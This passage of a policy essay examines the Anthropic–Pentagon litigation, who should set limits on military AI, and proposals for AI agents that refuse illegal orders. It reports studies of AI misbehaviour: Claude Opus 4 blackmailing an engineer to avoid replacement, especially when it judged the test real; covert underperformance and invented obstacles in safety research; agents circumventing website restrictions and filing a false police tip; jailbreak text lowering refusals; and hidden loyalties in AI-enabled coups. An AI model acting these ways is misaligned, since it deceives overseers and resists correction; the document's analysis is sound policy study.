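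The courts also read some of the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

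On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

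### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a company cannot expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and another supplier might prohibit something most voters want, such as defending an ally.

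Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. It argued that it was describing what its product could safely do, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Because the department could replace Anthropic, the company had little power to veto its decisions, which weakens the charge that Anthropic was dictating policy. But if other vendors will do the work, one company's refusal may protect very few people from surveillance.

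Two groups that filed a brief supporting Anthropic think neither side should set these limits. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF, a digital rights organization, objects to a system in which a few people at the military and an AI company decide in closed negotiations how much privacy the public gets. It blames Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants Congress to decide.

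In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, Huddleston (2026) proposes limiting how agencies use the data they hold and ending their bulk purchases of personal data they could not otherwise obtain. She would also reform Section 702, the foreign surveillance law under which the FBI made its improper searches, and require warrants or similar approval for powerful new tools. She wants an accountable human involved in decisions to kill, but does not want to ban other military uses of AI.

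A statute would bind every agency, whichever supplier it used, and voters could see who had passed it. Somebody would still need to detect breaches inside secret programs, such as the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001.

### What "lawful" restrains

A promise to use AI only lawfully is only as strict as the law. American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, including some that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A clerk could read only a small part of the data, but an AI system could go through all of it and build a profile of every person it covers. Many people would call that mass surveillance, but it may well be lawful.

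The law on autonomous weapons gives the agency that uses them even more discretion. The Defense Department's main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department wrote the directive, can change it, and decides what counts as appropriate.

The department's lawyers are the first to decide whether a particular use is legal. A court can correct them only if somebody learns of the use and has the right to sue. The Bush administration believed, or at least argued, that its warrantless surveillance was legal, so a supplier whose contract required it to allow "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual grounds to object.

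The word still restrains officials who know something is illegal and fear prosecution after the government changes. Anthropic's exclusions were not much stronger. The department would have decided in practice how much surveillance counted as "mass", and Anthropic could not have checked. Either wording relied on people inside the government to refuse or to report a breach.

### Orders that need many people

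In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it. Walters locked it in his safe and later gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the agency had acted on it. In 1974 the attempts to misuse the tax agency became part of an article of impeachment against Nixon.

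The White House needed Walters because it could not audit hundreds of people itself. When an order needs many people to carry it out, each of them has a chance to stop or expose it. Suppose each person who receives an illegal order has a 2 percent chance of refusing publicly, independently of the others. If the order needs 3 people, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. If it needs 100, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

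In practice, officials deciding whether to refuse an order look at what their colleagues do, as in the coordination game between a ruler and two groups, so an office may refuse together or not at all. In 1937, nearly every Soviet procurator obeyed out of fear. A superior can also replace those who refuse, if others are willing to take their jobs. Walters succeeded partly because his superior backed him.

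### What changes when AI does the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and so have to keep enough of them content. If AI did most of this work, governments could neglect citizens with far fewer consequences. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each agency automated for ordinary reasons such as speed and price. Meanwhile, citizens would lose influence over the economy as companies stopped needing their labor.

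In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that others use, and those models might pass it on to the models they help design. A small group could also keep for itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems.

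Replacing 100 officials with 100 copies of one model changes the earlier calculation. The copies have the same training, so they are likely to make the same choice about the same order. If the model would comply, more copies add no protection. A superior can also try again, because a fresh copy may not remember the first request, as Walters would have. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order 98 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. After 100 attempts with different wording, the chance that it has complied at least once is about 87 percent.

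The most obvious objection is that governments still need people for physical force. AI agents work through computers, and arresting somebody takes police officers, so the check would weaken first in offices. Selecting tax returns for audit, searching messages and drafting legal justifications are all computer work, and acting on Nixon's list required little besides such work.

Another objection is that human refusal was never very reliable. The NKVD found enough people to sentence three-quarters of a million prisoners. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would protect the public better than frightened officials do. Citizens, courts and journalists could also use AI to find abuses, but they may not be able to see the government's records, and the government may have better models.

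Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* can also reply that people would still vote and own property, and could ask their own AI systems to defend their interests. But voting restrains a government only if the losers leave office, and they have less reason to leave if no one they depend on will desert them.

Oil offers indirect evidence, because a government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing reliance on resources made them more authoritarian. If Haber and Menaldo are right, established institutions may survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers. But oil states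 still needed soldiers and clerks, so neither study tests what happens when a government can do without them too.

### Agents that would refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes building AI agents that refuse to break the law, as the officials they replace could. It concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A loyal agent consistently acts for its user's benefit and as the user instructs. If it breaks the law whenever this serves its user, the article calls it an "AI henchman". A law-following agent is also loyal, but it refuses illegal actions.

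A henchman would often obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who drives carefully to avoid being searched. In Becker's terms, it breaks a rule whenever its user's gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment (p) times the size of the penalty (F). This makes it most dangerous in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from liability for illegal acts. F may therefore be close to zero, and keeping a program secret keeps p low too.

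O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights. Existing law directs its commands at people and treats machines as their tools. The proposal argues that agents able to read a law, reason about it and try to comply should have to do so. Developers would have to design agents to obey the law, and courts could still hold the people behind the agents liable.

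The agents would follow a core set of laws that includes constitutional law, serious criminal law and the basic rules on injuring others, but they would not have to obey every law perfectly. They could take some actions of doubtful legality, as a human official sometimes must. The article leaves open exactly which laws belong in the core.

Penalties after the fact might be enough for most uses of AI. For government and other high-stakes work, *Law-Following AI* proposes that anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent first show that it follows the law, much as airliners need approval before they enter service. Prior approval suits cases where later penalties are weak, but an agency would have to wait for it even when its purpose was urgent and legal.

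The Washington ruling on Anthropic could discourage suppliers from building AI agents that refuse illegal orders. If training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, then training it to refuse illegal orders apparently does too. Under that reading, the Defense Department could treat a law-following agent as a supply chain risk because it might refuse an order during a war. Congress could remove the conflict by requiring such refusals, but a supplier that builds them in before Congress acts takes a commercial risk.

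### Who would verify the agent

If an office under the president approved the president's agents, approval would depend on the person it was meant to restrain. At the Defense Department, the military and outside cloud companies tested each Claude model before use, while Anthropic only answered questions and requests. These tests are a sensible way to find out whether a model works, but they would be weak evidence that it refuses the department's own illegal orders. A court or an auditor working for the legislature would be more independent, if its staff had the necessary skills and clearance to see secret systems.

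Testing cannot rule out rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that an agent obeys fewer than one in 1,000 illegal orders, testers need about 3,000 varied trials in which it refuses every time. An agency that gave agents that passed this test 100,000 illegal orders in a year could still have almost 100 of them carried out.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation seemed to be an evaluation. The model's statements may not have caused the difference, but a good result in a recognizable test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

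Inspectors would also have to check that the tested model is the one in use, since an agency could retrain it later or give it new instructions. And an agent can refuse only what it recognizes as illegal. The purpose of the list Dean handed Walters was obvious, but a more careful official could divide the job, asking one agent to match names to tax records and another to rank the records by errors, without telling either how the names were chosen.

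### When courts and the executive disagree

An AI agent that schedules deportation flights may receive a court order to stop them and an instruction from the homeland security secretary to continue. If the order is clear, the agent should obey it until a higher court lifts it, as a human official should. Where no court has ruled, the agent could follow the executive's view of the law unless that view is plainly untenable. This rule would have stopped the rearrests outside the detention center in Colorado, if the agent had known about the order.

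Judge Boasberg's case is harder, because his spoken and written orders differed. An agent could pause the flights and ask the judge what he meant. A few hours' delay would have harmed the government much less than the flights harmed the men on board. But in a military operation a similar pause might get people killed, which was the department's stated fear about Claude. Somebody would have to decide in advance which actions can wait, and the executive would have an interest in keeping that list short.

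The Anthropic dispute shows that an agent may need to apply two rulings at once. An agent managing defense contracts in October 2026 could lawfully have excluded Claude from work covered by the 2018 act. But it would have had to refuse Hegseth's wider order barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, because Lin had set it aside.

### Which law an agent should follow when the regime changes

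An agent that followed German law in 1936 would have helped the Gestapo, because the government had changed the law to exempt its secret police from review by the courts. *Law-Following AI* bases part of its case on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, and that argument offers little support for obeying a dictatorship's laws.

Suppose the Soviet government had used AI agents in 1937. An agent that followed the constitution's text would have refused to carry out mass arrests without approval from a court or procurator, but one that deferred to the chief procurator, who had waived that rule, would have carried them out. In Hart's theory, the practice of officials determines what counts as law. If AI agents replace most of those officials, the agents' designers partly decide which practice continues.

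Designers could make the agents loyal to the constitution as it stood on a certain date. The agents would then resist a coup, but they would also resist legitimate change, such as an amendment or a peaceful revolution. Designers could instead give the agents a few prohibitions that no later law can remove, such as a ban on helping to cancel an election. Someone would have to write those prohibitions, and if a private company does, Thayer's complaint about accountability applies again.

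Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind into the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It notes there that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to refuse to cooperate in one, even if Anthropic makes the request. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges that some models trained for specialized purposes do not fully fit it, and the agents that most need such a rule may be specialized ones.

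### Do current models refuse?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) compared language models with people directly. Participants instructed either a person or a model to report die rolls for money or declare income for tax. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, and most of the models in 60 to 95 percent. Explicit warnings against cheating on the particular task lowered the models' rate of compliance but usually did not bring it to zero. The stakes were small, and people might behave differently if their jobs were at risk.

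*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) tested more serious offenses, including fraud and cybercrime. It gave models 110 harmful tasks, each with several variants, and simulated tools to carry them out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85 percent of the requests, GPT-4o about half and Mistral Large 2 about 1 percent. Adding a standard text designed to defeat a model's safeguards reduced refusals to about 17 percent for Claude and 14 percent for GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's rates. The differences between developers are more informative, because a government that wants a compliant agent can choose the developer whose model refuses least.

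Some models have behaved rather like henchmen. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked models to play the head of a financial company that could secretly use customers' money to cover its debts. A law-following agent would not have used the money in any version of the test, but the models' willingness to do so varied with expected profit, attitude to risk and the strictness of regulation, much as economic theory predicts.

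Models also do things, unasked, that might be illegal if a person did them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this is poorly suited to obeying court orders. Fortune reported that in July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These cases came to light separately from the summer's break-ins.

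OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a different failure. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as AI capabilities research, but about 10 percent when the work was presented as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company did not find its exact cause.

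OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. In government, it matters whether a refusal is open or hidden. Walters showed the list to his superior, who could have overruled him, and the list later served as evidence. If he had pretended to run the audits and lost the files, Congress would have learned less, and the same trick could have blocked a legal tax investigation. OpenAI's finding also gives some support to the Defense Department's worry that a model might fail it without warning, though the finding concerns another company's model and ordinary coding tasks.

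None of these tests gave a model a real government order that a court had already ruled illegal. Doing so would test more directly whether an agent could replace Walters, and testers could build cases from published judgments. They would also need to record whether the model refused openly.

### When every breach is caught

Refusing to break the law is different from enforcing it against others, but the same abilities let an AI agent do both. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will interpret, write and enforce law as well as be subject to it. If such agents could watch everyone, governments might come close to punishing every breach.

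Legislatures have mostly written laws assuming that people will break them and usually get away with it. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers each to write software that would issue speeding tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. The law and the data were identical, so the programmers' choices in effect determined how severe the law would be.

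Penalties may also be far too high once detection is certain. If a litterer has a 1 percent chance of paying a $500 fine, the expected penalty is $5. With certain detection, a $5 fine would deter a risk-neutral person equally well, and keeping the $500 fine would make the expected penalty a hundred times higher. Legislatures could reduce such fines, but they would have to do so for thousands of offenses, and governments that collect the money would have a reason to wait.

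Complete records would also help a government choose whom to punish when nearly everyone has broken some rule. In Ledeneva's account, Russian officials had to send a fire inspector or the tax police to find a violation. An AI system could keep a current list of everyone's offenses, which the government could use against anyone who criticized a minister. Prosecuting everyone equally would prevent this selective punishment, but only by applying bad laws to more people.

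People have sometimes helped to end unjust laws by breaking them undetected. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal officials had to return people who had escaped from slavery, and hiding them was a crime. Many people hid them anyway. Perfect enforcement would have sent far more people back into slavery and jailed those who helped them.

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by limiting what law-following agents have to do. The law could require an agent to refuse to commit crimes for its user without requiring it to search for or report the user's past crimes. Continuous monitoring of officials would be easier to justify than monitoring of private citizens. For example, an agent controlled by the courts could check each detention against the orders that protect the detainee, and alert the judge to any conflict before a plane carrying the detainee leaves.
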